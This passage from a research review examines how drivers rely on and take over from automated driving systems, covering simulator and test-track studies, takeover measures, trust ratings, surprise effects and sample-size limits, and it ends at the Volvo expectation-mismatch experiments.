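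*Differences in drivers' dependence on AR warning information in urban driving environments* (Huo and Rubanka, 2025) compared novice and experienced drivers who used augmented-reality warnings, which a head-up display shows over the view of the road. Pedestrians suddenly ran into the road, first when drivers had no warning system and later when they had one that failed to warn them. The study measured dependence by how many seconds away the pedestrian was when the driver noticed.

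In daylight, novices relaxed and depended on the warnings, while experienced drivers continued to rely on their own observation. At night, both groups stayed attentive and depended little on the warnings. Ebinger and colleagues likewise found that people rely less on a system when driving seems dangerous.

Busy drivers may still be prone to over-reliance. Darkness makes the road more demanding and gives drivers a reason to watch it, whereas a phone or a video draws their attention away. The order of the conditions may also have hidden some dependence on the warning, because drivers had already seen one pedestrian run out before the warning failed. Drivers who depend on a warning may not depend equally on automated steering and braking.

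### Expected gain and time to decide

A driver who receives a suggestion from the car can follow or reject it, and either choice may turn out well or badly. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, modelled this decision by asking people how good or bad each outcome would be. In a questionnaire about avoiding a collision, overtaking and choosing a route, 315 people in China rated each combination of the system's suggestion and the driver's choice from −10 to 10, assuming the suggestion was correct. The average ratings for avoiding a collision at a junction were as follows.

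| | System suggests avoiding | System suggests not avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver avoids** | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| **Driver does not avoid** | −3.96 | 2.77 |

Real suggestions can be wrong, so the model weights the ratings by the system's accuracy, p. Over N decisions, the actual achieved gain is

AAG = Σ [p × PG + (1 − p) × PG′]

PG is the rating of the driver's choice if the suggestion is right, and PG′ is the rating of the same choice if the opposite suggestion is right. The optimal perceived gain, OPG, is the largest value this sum can take over all possible choices.

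Suppose a system that is 90 per cent accurate suggests not avoiding. A driver who follows the suggestion has an expected gain of 0.9 × 2.77 + 0.1 × (−3.96), or about 2.1. A driver who avoids anyway has an expected gain of 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 5.57, or about 0.8, so following is better. If the system is only 60 per cent accurate, the expected gains are about 0.1 for following and 2.4 for avoiding, so the driver should avoid regardless of what the system suggests. Following a suggestion not to avoid is the better choice only when accuracy is above about 79 per cent.

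Zhang, Hong and colleagues compared the model with the choices of 54 people at a desktop driving simulator. A voice announced that the system was 60, 90 or 99 per cent accurate and later suggested an action. Participants chose by pressing a key and did not learn the outcome. With no time limit, they took 3.5 seconds on average, and their gain was 15.4 per cent below the optimum.

Another 54 people did the same tasks with a time limit and a system that was 90 per cent accurate. Their shortfall was 24.4 per cent with 2.5 seconds to decide, 38.4 per cent with 1.5 seconds and 48.8 per cent with half a second. The published ratings imply that pressing keys at random would produce a shortfall of between 59 and 68 per cent, depending on the task, so participants with half a second were closer to guessing than to choosing well.

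When people had less time, they followed more of the car's suggestions in the collision task but more often took the cautious option in the overtaking and route tasks. One participant reported simply pressing the key for whatever the voice had suggested.

People with ample time followed the system more often as its accuracy rose, but always less often than its accuracy would suggest. Based on the ratings, following every suggestion was the best choice in all three tasks when the system was 90 per cent accurate, so by the model's standard these people relied on it too little.

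That standard is questionable. In the collision task, failing to avoid when necessary loses 9.53 points (5.57 minus −3.96), and avoiding needlessly loses 2.52 (2.77 minus 0.25). A collision therefore counts as less than four times as bad as a needless manoeuvre, and the optimal driver accepts up to a 21 per cent chance of one. If a collision counted as 50 times as bad, the limit would be about 2 per cent. A scale that stops at −10 leaves little room for such a difference, so some of the caution that Zhang, Hong and colleagues call irrational may be sensible.

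They also report correlations of 0.77 and 0.85 between achieved gain and the accuracy of people's decisions. These correlations support the model less than they seem to, because both measures depend on the same key presses, and a driver who follows the system tends to score well on both when the system is accurate. The model is more useful for showing how much choices worsen under time pressure. However, the times cover only a decision and a key press, and a driver who has to move a foot to the brake needs longer.

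### The first seconds after intervening

A car can still get closer to a collision after the driver decides to intervene. In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers Wang and Zhou studied that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged, typically by a small fraction of a second. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on another vehicle when the system disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of these, it came closer to a collision in the next five seconds than in the previous five, as measured by time to collision. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Wang and Zhou warn against reading this as a reaction time, since it also depends on how the vehicles slow down.

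In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which takeovers will end badly. Their model assumes bounded rationality, meaning that drivers pursue sensible goals with limited information, time and mental capacity.

1. **Perception.** The simulated driver misjudges distances to other vehicles by a random amount. At distance r, the standard deviation of the error is min(√(σ₀² + (kr)²), σmax), so errors start at σ₀, grow with distance and stop growing at σmax. The driver combines successive readings into a running estimate.
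2. **Sense of risk.** A closing vehicle incurs a penalty of c × tanh(1/τ), where τ is the estimated time until the driver reaches it. The penalty grows as τ shrinks but never exceeds c, which represents the driver's aversion to looming objects.
3. **Decision.** Ten times a second, the simulated driver chooses how to steer and whether to accelerate or brake. It has learned to do this by trial and error over many simulated journeys, with rewards for making progress and keeping to the lane and speed, and penalties for crashing or leaving the road.
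4. **Action.** Each chosen movement takes effect after a delay d of up to two seconds.
5. **Adaptation.** The program keeps 20 candidate sets of values for σ₀, σmax, c and d. It simulates the last half-second with each set, compares the results with what the real driver did, and gives more weight to the sets that match best. It repeats this as new data arrive.
6. **Prediction.** Using the updated values, the program simulates the next three seconds and flags any collision.

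If a driver brakes late for roadworks, parameter sets with long delays or large perception errors will match that behaviour best. The program will therefore predict that the driver's next correction will also be late.

Sun and colleagues tested the model with 41 people aged 20 to 35, who each made 32 takeovers in a simulator built around a real car cockpit. The car approached roadworks in its lane at 100 km/h and issued a takeover request 4 to 10 seconds before it would reach them. Until then, participants were watching the road, watching a video, playing a phone game or reading, so most of the conditions resemble Level 3 automation.

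In 200 takeovers that ended in a collision, the model predicted the collision at least one second ahead in 80.5 per cent of cases. The figure was 12 per cent for the same simulated driver without the cognitive limits, and 19.5 per cent for a calculation that assumed constant speed and direction. But a program that always predicted a collision would score 100 per cent on these cases. To judge the model as a warning system, we also need to know how often it predicts collisions in takeovers that end safely.

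Sun and colleagues also checked the inferred values against eye movements. On average, more than 75 per cent of the periods in which the model inferred unusually poor perception included some abnormal gaze. Many of these matches could have occurred by chance, because any overlap counted and one measure of gaze dispersion alone classed the lowest 10 per cent and highest 25 per cent of readings as abnormal. In about half of the periods of abnormal gaze, the model did not infer unusually poor perception.

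The model starts once the driver has pressed the brake, so it cannot predict who will fail to intervene. To predict that, researchers would need a measure they can take while the automation is still on. The most common candidate is a trust rating.

### Whether stated trust predicts behaviour

In the usual theory, drivers who trust a system more rely on it more, and they adjust their trust as they see how it performs. In Ebinger and colleagues' first two drives, average trust fell while takeovers and attention to the road increased, which fits this theory. But rain and swerving could have lowered trust and increased takeovers independently. A better test is whether, among drivers in the same situation, those who trust the car more also watch it less or intervene later.

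Ebinger and colleagues cite several previous studies that found a correlation between trust and monitoring and others that did not. Small samples could produce these mixed results even if the correlation is real. If the true correlation is 0.3, a study of 40 drivers has only about a 47 per cent chance of finding it statistically significant. A correlation of that size would also leave about 91 per cent of the variation in drivers' behaviour unexplained, so trust would be of little use for predicting what an individual driver will do.

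Over the five Munich drives, trust rose but the share of time drivers spent looking away from the road did not, perhaps because of the gaze monitor. If so, trust ratings predict behaviour better when drivers are free to act on their trust than when the car enforces attention.

Drivers' reports of their own alertness can be even more misleading. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a simulator study at Macquarie University in which people travelled about six kilometres in automated and manual modes. With the automation on, drivers rated their situation awareness higher than in manual driving, yet they travelled further before reacting to hazards. This was true both of hazards they could anticipate, such as a vehicle with its indicators on, and of surprises, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a sign.

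George Nasser, who led the study, attributes the result to drivers' growing trust in the system and their misunderstanding of what it does. Some of the delay may have been physical, since a driver who is not steering or braking has further to move to reach the controls. Downes's article, which the university published, gives no sample size, effect size or automation level, so it is evidence for the direction of the difference but not its size.

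Drivers' sense of how much they depend on a system may be just as unreliable. In Huo and Rubanka's study, drivers' sense of dependence was more strongly related to how intrusive they found the warnings than to how effective the warnings were. Drivers may report depending heavily on a display that irritates them, yet not realize they are waiting for warnings from one they barely notice.

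## Choosing the test setting and the measures

Drivers misjudge how alert they are and how much they depend on the car, so researchers have to observe what drivers do when the car makes a mistake. They can run the test on a desktop screen, in a simulator, with a virtual-reality headset, on a test track or on a public road. In the stopped-vehicle case, the setting determines whether drivers can feel that the car isn't braking, how far they must look from the display to the road, and whether a mistake could hurt anyone.

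### Relative and absolute validity

A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if it produces the same values as real driving, such as the same takeover time in seconds. It has relative validity if differences between conditions are in the same direction and of similar size to those in real driving, even if the values differ. For example, drivers might take over after 2.0 seconds with one warning and 2.6 seconds with another in a simulator, but after 1.6 and 2.2 seconds on the road. The simulator would then have relative but not absolute validity for takeover time.

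According to *User interface for in-vehicle systems with on-wheel finger spreading gestures* (2021), relative validity may be enough for generalising to real driving if researchers apply it carefully. That is reasonable for choosing between two displays, but setting a time budget or estimating how many drivers will hit the stopped vehicle requires absolute validity.

A more realistic simulator is not necessarily more valid. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites a review by Wynne and colleagues, who found that validity depends on which measure is compared. It identifies only one study of attention that compared a high-fidelity simulator with real roads, in which Robbins and colleagues concluded that the simulator reached absolute validity in situations of medium to high demand. This result concerns attention, so it does not show that takeover times would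 match as well.

Realism seems to affect takeover times. In the statistical model from *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), drivers took over sooner in high-fidelity simulators than in simpler ones. Urgency shortened takeover times in the simpler simulators but lengthened them in the high-fidelity ones, which makes little sense and probably reflects other differences between the experiments. Almost all the takeover times that researchers have pooled come from simulators, so this uncertainty affects most published figures.

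### From a desktop screen to a public road

A desktop study is the cheapest way to find out whether people notice a conflict and what they decide to do. In *Examining the Effects of Emotional Valence and Arousal on Takeover Performance* (2020), 32 students used a simulated Level 3 car on a 32-inch monitor and did not have to watch the road during automated driving. The rear view appeared in a window on the same monitor, so participants could check behind them without turning their heads. A video study simplifies the task further. Pressing a key to "take over" does not change what happens next, so the study can measure judgement but not takeover quality.

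Researchers can stage many conflicts on a desktop without writing their own simulator. Mihaylova, Reitmann and colleagues (2025) describe a free toolkit for an open-source driving simulator in *Injecting Conflict Situations in Autonomous Driving Simulation using CARLA*. The toolkit can fade the lane markings, block the lane with a vehicle or add noise to the car's camera. They chose conflicts that earlier researchers had rated as urgent or hard to resolve. The toolkit imitates Level 3 automation and requests a takeover when lane detection becomes uncertain. A researcher studying silent failures at Level 2 would have to suppress that request and keep the display looking normal.

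A fixed-base simulator adds a seat, a steering wheel and pedals, and often a whole cockpit. Sun and colleagues used the cockpit of a production car, the BYD Han, inside a curved screen lit by three projectors. Drivers in a cockpit have to move their eyes and feet roughly as far as they would in a car. A wide screen helps them judge speed, because much of the sense of speed comes from movement at the edges of vision.

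A fixed-base simulator could exaggerate under-reliance, however, because its cockpit does not move. In a real car, a driver who is unsure whether the car has detected an obstacle can feel the brakes begin to work. Without that cue, some drivers may intervene when the car is already responding.

The mismatch between what drivers see and what they feel can also make them sick. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reduced this risk in a fixed-base simulator at Delft by requesting takeovers only on straight roads. That precaution would rule out testing a car that drifts out of its lane in a bend. Screening out people prone to sickness, as the desktop study did, narrows the population to which the results apply.

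A moving simulator tilts and shifts the cockpit to imitate the feel of braking and steering. *PADA-AD Test* (Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2022) recommends one for takeover studies, citing evidence that motion affects many objective and subjective measures. But the platform can travel only a short distance, so it cannot fully reproduce long, hard braking.

A virtual-reality headset lets drivers look all around them at a fraction of the cost of a large simulator, but it hides their hands and the real controls. Sportillo, Paljic and colleagues (2018), in *Light Virtual Reality Systems for the Training of Conditionally Automated Vehicle Drivers*, partly solved this problem by drawing a virtual steering wheel that matched the position and movement of the real one. Headsets also have a narrower field of view than the naked eye, and small symbols can be hard to read, so if a driver misses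 a grey steering symbol, the researcher has to check that it was legible.

Sportillo and colleagues used a slide-show manual, a fixed-base simulator or a headset to train 60 people to use a Level 3 car, then tested everyone in a high-end simulator. Average reaction times were 5.15 seconds after the manual, 3.17 after the fixed-base simulator and 3.16 after the headset, so the headset trained people about as well as the fixed-base simulator. The experiment did not compare driving in a headset with real driving, and Sportillo and colleagues call for tests in real vehicles.

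On a test track, drivers feel real braking and steering, and researchers can use a soft dummy as the stopped vehicle. But participants know the track is closed and somebody has planned for their safety. Sudden events are also harder to stage. Schömig and colleagues explored moving their simulator test to a track and concluded that the move would require a lot of adaptation for limited benefit.

Public roads have real traffic and danger, so it would be unethical to let a participant drive towards a stopped vehicle. One solution is a "Wizard of Oz" car, in which a hidden person imitates the automation. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues) describes a test of such a car in Dutch traffic jams, with eight professional driving assessors as participants. Each participant sat in the back with a dummy steering wheel and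 watched the road on a television, while a professional drove from the front. The car imitated Level 3, but the experimenters asked participants to monitor it and take over whenever they thought it necessary, which is closer to Level 2.

The participants received 88 takeover requests and took over another 43 times unprompted. To take over, they pressed two buttons, after which the hidden driver carried on driving. The method can therefore show when people want control, but not how well they would steer. The results also depend on the experimenter. One experimenter issued non-urgent requests relatively often. The other three more often let a situation develop, for example by letting the gap ahead grow, and their participants took over unprompted more often.

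Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite earlier road research by Eriksson and colleagues (2017), in which drivers responded faster than in simulators. If this is generally true, simulator times are conservative estimates of response times on the road, though the difference could shrink once drivers get used to a system.

### Requested and voluntary takeovers in a headset

*Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (Ansar and Farooq, 2024) analysed 304 takeovers by 104 people in a simulated Level 3 car. Participants wore a VR headset and resumed control by pulling a trigger behind a steering wheel. In a mandatory takeover, the car requested a takeover, for example because a broken-down vehicle was blocking the lane and the driver had to steer around it. In a discretionary takeover, the driver chose to resume control without a request.

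One group made only mandatory takeovers, another made only discretionary ones, and a third made both. Ansar and Farooq also varied the weather, the lighting, the traffic and whether the driver was doing another task. Sessions lasted about 30 minutes and included training. About a third of the data came from the laboratory's earlier experiments. Students made 226 of the 304 takeovers, and people aged 40 or over made only 20.

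The researchers measured the car's movement for four seconds after each takeover. The table gives averages for each driver's first takeover. On both stability indices, a lower number means steadier driving.

| | Discretionary | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (metres per second) | 23.66 | 21.04 |
| Acceleration (metres per second squared) | −0.50 | −0.94 |
| Forward instability index | 0.84 | 1.45 |
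| Sideways instability index | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Drivers were steadier when they chose the moment of takeover themselves. But the mandatory takeovers also required them to avoid an obstacle, which itself involves braking and steering, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of choosing when to take over from the effect of having an easier manoeuvre.

A car that drifted steadily off the road would score as perfectly stable on the sideways index. The index divides the standard deviation of the car's sideways movement between successive frames by the average movement. A steady drift covers the same distance in every frame, so its standard deviation would be zero.

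In mandatory takeovers, participants responded after 2.63 seconds on average. Because the participants knew what would happen, Ansar and Farooq multiplied this average by 1.35, a correction used in earlier work on road design, to estimate a response time of 3.55 seconds for a surprised driver. They classed every slower response as unsafe. This limit does not depend on how far away the hazard was, so a response could be classed as unsafe even if it left plenty of time. They also left crashes out of this analysis, which removed the clearest examples of unsafe takeovers.

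People who had experienced a change of control before were more likely to respond within the limit. Familiarity with automated vehicles also appeared to help, but the effect was not statistically significant in the main model. Familiar drivers also reported a higher mental workload in mandatory takeovers, although those who had ridden in an automated shuttle reported a lower workload in discretionary takeovers.

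Fewer than 2 per cent of participants reported dizziness, and the researchers stopped their sessions. This suggests that short headset studies are practical, at least with mostly young volunteers. Researchers have also used headsets to stage conflicts involving a motorcyclist or legal limits. However, Ansar and Farooq did not compare their results with real driving, so the 2.63 seconds is not an estimate for the road. They also did not establish whether each discretionary takeover was needed, so their data cannot show over-reliance or under-reliance.

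### The PADA-AD test

Results from different laboratories are hard to compare because researchers use their own roads, hazards and distracting tasks. Schömig and colleagues developed a standard simulator test for German car manufacturers and suppliers. Its name stands for perception, awareness, decision and action in automated driving. They intend it mainly for comparing designs of Level 3 cars during development, not for final approval.

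The driver travels along a three-lane motorway at 100 km/h with the automation on. For about 45 seconds, the driver repeatedly picks out the largest circle on a screen low in the centre of the car. The car then requests a takeover just as a row of safety beacons appears across the lane 221 metres ahead. The driver has eight seconds to change lanes.

This happens 12 times in about 15 minutes, and the situation varies so that drivers cannot repeat one learned response. They may have to move left or right, cross one lane or two, or brake first to let a faster vehicle pass. In four of the 12 sections their own lane is clear, so they do not need to change lanes.

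Schömig and colleagues tested and refined the method in five experiments in a moving simulator. In the first, with six employees, drivers could hear the approaching traffic appear and could see it through the side window without checking a mirror, so the researchers removed the sound and moved the traffic further back. In the second, with ten other people, drivers braked less often when no traffic was approaching. Drivers also responded more slowly to a soft takeover sound than to an urgent one, as in the first experiment.

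The third experiment tested whether a flashing light in the door mirror helped 20 drivers notice traffic behind them. When there was traffic, they took over faster with the light, but takeover quality did not improve. In the fourth experiment, another 20 drivers had 5.5 seconds to take over instead of eight. They reacted sooner and more forcefully, and had more critical encounters, including collisions with the obstacle. The light did not make them faster, though it still reduced collisions with traffic from behind. Schömig and colleagues concluded that 5.5 seconds left drivers too little time to understand the situation, and kept the eight-second limit.

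These experiments show that the test can detect differences between designs, but not that the same differences would occur on a real road, which is what validity means in comparisons of simulators with real driving.

The fifth experiment adapted the test to Level 2. Thirty drivers kept their hands on the wheel and watched a video. The experimenters had asked them to watch it but stay ready to intervene. The car did not request a takeover. Ten drivers received a warning whenever they looked away for more than four seconds, ten received a monitoring request ten seconds before the obstacle, and ten received neither. Drivers who received the warning or the monitoring request tended to notice the obstacle and intervene sooner, but drivers varied so much that none of the differences was statistically significant.

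Obstacles that appear suddenly suit a Level 3 test better than a Level 2 test. A Level 3 driver who has been picking out circles cannot tell that the beacons have only just appeared. An attentive Level 2 driver would see them appear and would have no chance to spot the hazard early, which good monitoring should make possible. The Level 3 version also requests a takeover in all 12 sections, so it never tests whether drivers leave the car in control when it is driving correctly.

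### Measures and their traps

Most takeover studies use some of the measures in the PADA-AD test.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Takeover time | Time from the request to the first action that switches the automation off |
| Time to collision | Gap to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it |
| Peak braking and sideways acceleration | Largest values between the request and the obstacle |
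| Lane-keeping | Standard deviation of the car's position in the lane for ten seconds after the obstacle |
| Glance times | Time from the request to the first look at the road and the first look in a mirror |
| Criticality rating | Driver's rating of the situation, from 0 (imperceptible) to 10 (uncontrollable) |

In a silent failure, the car issues no takeover request, so the researcher can instead measure takeover time from the moment an attentive driver could first have seen that the car was wrong. In the stopped-vehicle case, this might be when the car passes the point where it would normally have started braking.

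Average takeover time can also make a bad design look good. Suppose all 20 drivers using one display take over, in an average of three seconds. With another display, 15 drivers take over in an average of 2.5 seconds and five never do. The second display has the better average only because the five who failed have no takeover time. Researchers should therefore report how many drivers took over before the deadline and how quickly.

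The minimum time to collision shows how close a driver came to hitting something. A car 30 metres from an obstacle and closing at 10 metres per second has three seconds left. But if a car follows five metres behind another at the same speed, its time to collision is infinite because the gap isn't closing. The driver would still have almost no time to react if the car in front braked. Time headway, which is the gap divided by the following car's speed, does reflect this danger. At 20 metres per second, it would be only 0.25 seconds. Researchers also use different thresholds for time to collision. Schömig and colleagues count less than one second as a near-crash, while the Munich researchers classed anything below 1.5 seconds as critical.

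Hard braking may be a sign of panic or what the situation requires. In the first PADA-AD experiment, drivers who heard the soft sound braked later and harder than those who heard the urgent one, yet came about equally close to the obstacle, so measuring only minimum time to collision would have missed the difference. Braking also does not prove that a driver saw the danger. Drivers braked even when they had no need to slow down, apparently because braking was the easiest way to switch the automation off.

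Glance measures can overestimate or underestimate how well a driver understands the situation. A driver may look at a stopped vehicle but assume the car has detected it. In the first PADA-AD experiment, drivers could also know about the traffic behind them without looking in a mirror.

Questionnaires can show what a driver believed about the car, which pedal data cannot. But participants who are asked about danger after every event learn what the experiment is about, and a driver who has just avoided a crash may remember being more alert than they were. It is safer to ask about the conflict only after the last event.

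### What physiological signals add

Physiological signals can, in principle, measure a driver's state while the automation is still on. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) recorded these signals from 38 drivers in a simulator. The car issued a spoken takeover request, as a Level 3 car would, because of either a pedestrian entering the road or a crashed vehicle. Before the request, drivers had no other task, held a conversation or did a memory task. The experimenters asked them to respond naturally and safely.

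The type of hazard affected driving much more than the type of task did. Drivers needed about 15 seconds from their first action to get clear of the pedestrian and about 9 seconds to get clear of the crashed vehicle. The tasks made no significant difference to this time.

Some physiological signals differed between tasks, but not as Azimi and colleagues had expected. Sweat-related changes in skin conductance, which usually indicate arousal, were more numerous when drivers had no task. In the pedestrian events, they averaged about 4.9 with no task and 2.0 during the memory task. An optical sensor on the forehead also detected less oxygenated blood in some of the conversation and memory conditions than with no task. Azimi and colleagues suggest that watching the automation may itself be demanding, or that drivers neglected the other tasks to watch the road.

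Differences in recording length may explain the skin-conductance result more simply. Longer recordings contain more responses, and the number of responses per minute did not differ significantly between tasks. Dividing the average counts by the average rates suggests that the recordings lasted about 1.5 minutes without a task and 0.7 minutes with the memory task.

The heart data are also doubtful. Azimi and colleagues measured heart-rate variability, the variation in time between beats, which tends to fall under stress. They found no significant overall effect of task or hazard. Their average variability, roughly 200 milliseconds, is several times higher than is typical for healthy adults. They discarded recordings only if successive intervals differed by more than 2.5 seconds. At 75 beats per minute, missing one beat lengthens an interval by only 0.8 seconds, so many such errors could have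 remained in the data.

Azimi and colleagues argue that physiological signals can reveal differences that driving behaviour does not. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because the statistical models compare tasks and hazards but do not test whether drivers with particular signals took over worse. Until researchers show that link, physiological signals are better used alongside a measure of behaviour than in place of one.

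The simulator also recorded the car's movement too slowly to measure peak braking reliably. It took one reading per second, and a short, hard press of the brake can fall between two readings. Ansar and Farooq took ten readings per second.

### Why only the first failure is a surprise

Until a car first fails without warning, a driver may believe that it never will. After that, the driver knows that it can and that the experiment includes failures. Researchers can still use later failures to learn how well drivers cope, but not how they would respond to a first failure on an ordinary commute.

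Practice changes behaviour quickly. Schömig and colleagues saw strong learning and expectation effects in their first experiment, and cut the number of scenarios partly for that reason. In the Delft simulator, each participant completed nine sessions, and the car requested a takeover 30 to 60 seconds into each one. By the third session, participants almost certainly expected it. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite two road studies in which drivers also responded faster over repeated rides.

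Instructions can lead drivers to expect a failure before the first trial. In the PADA-AD test, experimenters tell drivers that the system may not cope with some situations and that the driver will sometimes need to change lanes. This is fair when the driver must respond to a request, but it would spoil a test of silent failures. The experimenter can explain that Level 2 requires the driver to watch the road without saying that the car will make a mistake. Even then, people in a laboratory probably expect something to happen.

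Ansar and Farooq multiplied an expected response time by 1.35, but this cannot reproduce the effect of surprise. Some surprised drivers may never respond, and scaling the response times of those who did cannot estimate how many would not.

A better design gives each participant one silent failure after the car has behaved correctly for a long time. The Munich researchers did this late on the fifth day of driving. To compare two displays, the researcher randomly assigns each driver to one display and compares only the drivers' responses to the first failure. The researcher can add further failures but should analyse them separately.

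When participants experience several conditions, the researcher should counterbalance the order so that practice does not always favour the same one. With two displays, half the drivers start with each. With four displays, the researcher can divide the drivers among the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, so that each display appears once in every position and follows every other display once. The researcher should also counterbalance the events, both those in which the car is right and those in which it is wrong.

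Azimi and colleagues did not fully randomise the order of their hazards, and the pedestrian consistently came before the crashed vehicle. Drivers may therefore have dealt with the crashed vehicle faster partly because they had practised. Counterbalancing would have spread the practice evenly across the hazards, but it would not have made the second event a surprise. Counterbalancing also works poorly when one condition has a lasting effect. A driver who has just seen one display miss a vehicle may distrust the next display, while a driver who sees them in the other order has no such reason for distrust.

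### How many drivers a test needs

Testing one true surprise per driver makes data expensive, and a small study with no failures can look more reassuring than it should. Suppose 40 drivers each encounter the stopped vehicle once, and all of them brake in time. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)^40. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies

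(1 − p)^40 = 0.05

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or about 7 per cent. The study is therefore compatible with one driver in 14 hitting the vehicle. A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of drivers.

| Drivers tested, with no misses | Miss rate that the result still allows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

One miss among the 40 would raise the limit to about 11 per cent. These figures hold only if the participants resemble the drivers who will use the car and the miss rate in the simulator matches the rate on the road, so the real uncertainty is larger.

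Schömig and colleagues recommend at least ten people per condition, which they describe as an economical compromise. With two separate groups of ten, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in average takeover time only if it is about 1.3 standard deviations. A sample this small may be enough to identify a badly designed warning sound, but not to show that drivers rarely miss a stopped vehicle.

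Giving 40 drivers ten failures each would not solve the problem, because only 40 of the 400 trials would be first failures. The limit for a surprised driver would still be 7 per cent.

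## Testing drivers when the car's driving or messages are wrong

Researchers at Volvo Cars tested how drivers in a real car on a test track respond when the automation fails once without warning. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation, equivalent to Level 2, for 30 minutes. The car ahead then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Seventy-six of the drivers had to intervene to avoid the object, and 21 of them (28 per cent) hit it while looking at it.

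### An obstacle after half an hour of good driving

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used video to work out what these 76 drivers did in the last seconds. They drove a Volvo XC90 on a rural-road track near Gothenburg, at up to 70 km/h, behind a car steered by a robot. A safety driver in the back seat imitated the automation.

The experimenters had told all 76 drivers to supervise continuously and intervene whenever necessary. Sixteen read instructions and 60 had classroom training. The examples of when drivers must act included objects in the lane, so the drivers had heard about this kind of hazard half an hour before encountering it.

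The object first came into view about 11 seconds before impact, as the car passed over a crest. The lead car then hid it again until about three seconds (60 metres) before impact. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. At 70 km/h, a driver braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 32 metres to stop and so must start at least 1.6 seconds before impact. Drivers could start steering round the object slightly later. Nearly everyone who avoided it did so by steering, and only six of those 55 drivers braked at all.

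The experimenters required 30 of the drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The other 46 could take them off.

| | Hit the stationary car | Hit the garbage bag |
|---|---|---|
| **Hands required on the wheel** | 5 of 15 (33%) | 4 of 15 (27%) |
| **Hands not required** | 3 of 15 (20%) | 9 of 31 (29%) |

The groups are small, and even the overall figure of 28 per cent is compatible with a true crash rate of about 19 to 39 per cent. The setting may also have raised the rate. There was no other traffic, the stationary car was an inflatable dummy, and two members of the research team sat behind the driver, so some participants may have assumed that nobody would let them get hurt. Still, even a rate near 19 per cent would be alarming, because an attentive driver had time to handle the event.

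All 76 drivers used the automation, so their crashes don't tell us how many people would have hit the object while driving manually. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study that compared the two, suggests that automation makes a difference. When a hazard developed, drivers using hands-off Level 2 automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later than manual drivers and came closer to a collision. Most manual drivers acted before they were forced to. There was little sign that drivers using the automation first looked at the hazard later, so the delay seems to have occurred between looking and acting.

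### Seeing the obstacle without expecting to act

Drivers on the Volvo track showed the same gap between looking and acting. In the last two seconds, all but one of the 76 drivers looked at the road continuously. Drivers who crashed and those who didn't differed mainly before the object appeared, when about 70 per cent of the future crashers were looking ahead, compared with about 86 per cent of the others.

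Pipkorn and colleagues timed when drivers visibly showed surprise, put their hands on the wheel, steered and braked. Drivers who crashed generally did the first three later. About a third of them never touched the wheel, nearly half never steered, and none braked.

The stationary car and the garbage bag seem to have produced different kinds of crash. Every driver who avoided an object steered, so the drivers who never steered all crashed. Only one of the eight drivers who hit the car never steered, so the other seven steered too late. Of the 13 who hit the bag, about nine never steered. A bag looks smaller than a car and grows more slowly in the driver's view. In the third experiment, which compared the objects under the same instructions, drivers showed surprise about 6.5 seconds before reaching the bag and 8.5 seconds before reaching the car.

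Some drivers may also have seen the bag clearly and chosen to drive over it because they judged it safe. The drivers' own accounts suggest that this is not the main explanation. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 95 per cent of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act, and 77 per cent said that they had not realised they needed to act or had realised it too late.

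Victor and colleagues use the term "expectation mismatch" for cases in which the driver sees the threat but expects the car to deal with it, and the car does not. They conclude that drivers are engaged in driving only when they understand that they have to act, and that watching the threat or having hands on the wheel is not enough.

The drivers' trust ratings are consistent with this explanation. After the event, each driver rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle it, on a scale from 1 to 7.

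| Trust in the automation to handle the event | Drivers | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| High | 46 | 21 |
| Middle | 4 | 0 |
| Low | 26 | 0 |

High-trust and low-trust drivers showed surprise at almost the same moment, about 7.5 seconds before the object. But the median low-trust driver began steering 1.91 seconds before reaching it, and the median high-trust driver 1.10 seconds before. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in the 0.81 seconds between them.

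These ratings are weaker evidence than the table suggests, because drivers gave them after they knew the outcome. A driver who has just hit a stationary car may explain the crash by saying they trusted the automation, and one who swerved early may conclude that they didn't. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the relationship as an association, not a cause. A firmer test is to vary trust beforehand, as in a study they cite by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018). It found more collisions when trust in the automated car was high, which supports a causal reading.

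High trust also did not always lead to a crash, since 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object. Those 25 steered only slightly later than the low-trust drivers. They also seemed to show surprise earlier than the high-trust drivers who crashed, although this difference did not meet the strict threshold Pipkorn and colleagues set to allow for multiple comparisons. A driver who notices a hazard early may have time to discover that the car isn't responding, even if they first assumed it would.

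### How an expectation could delay steering

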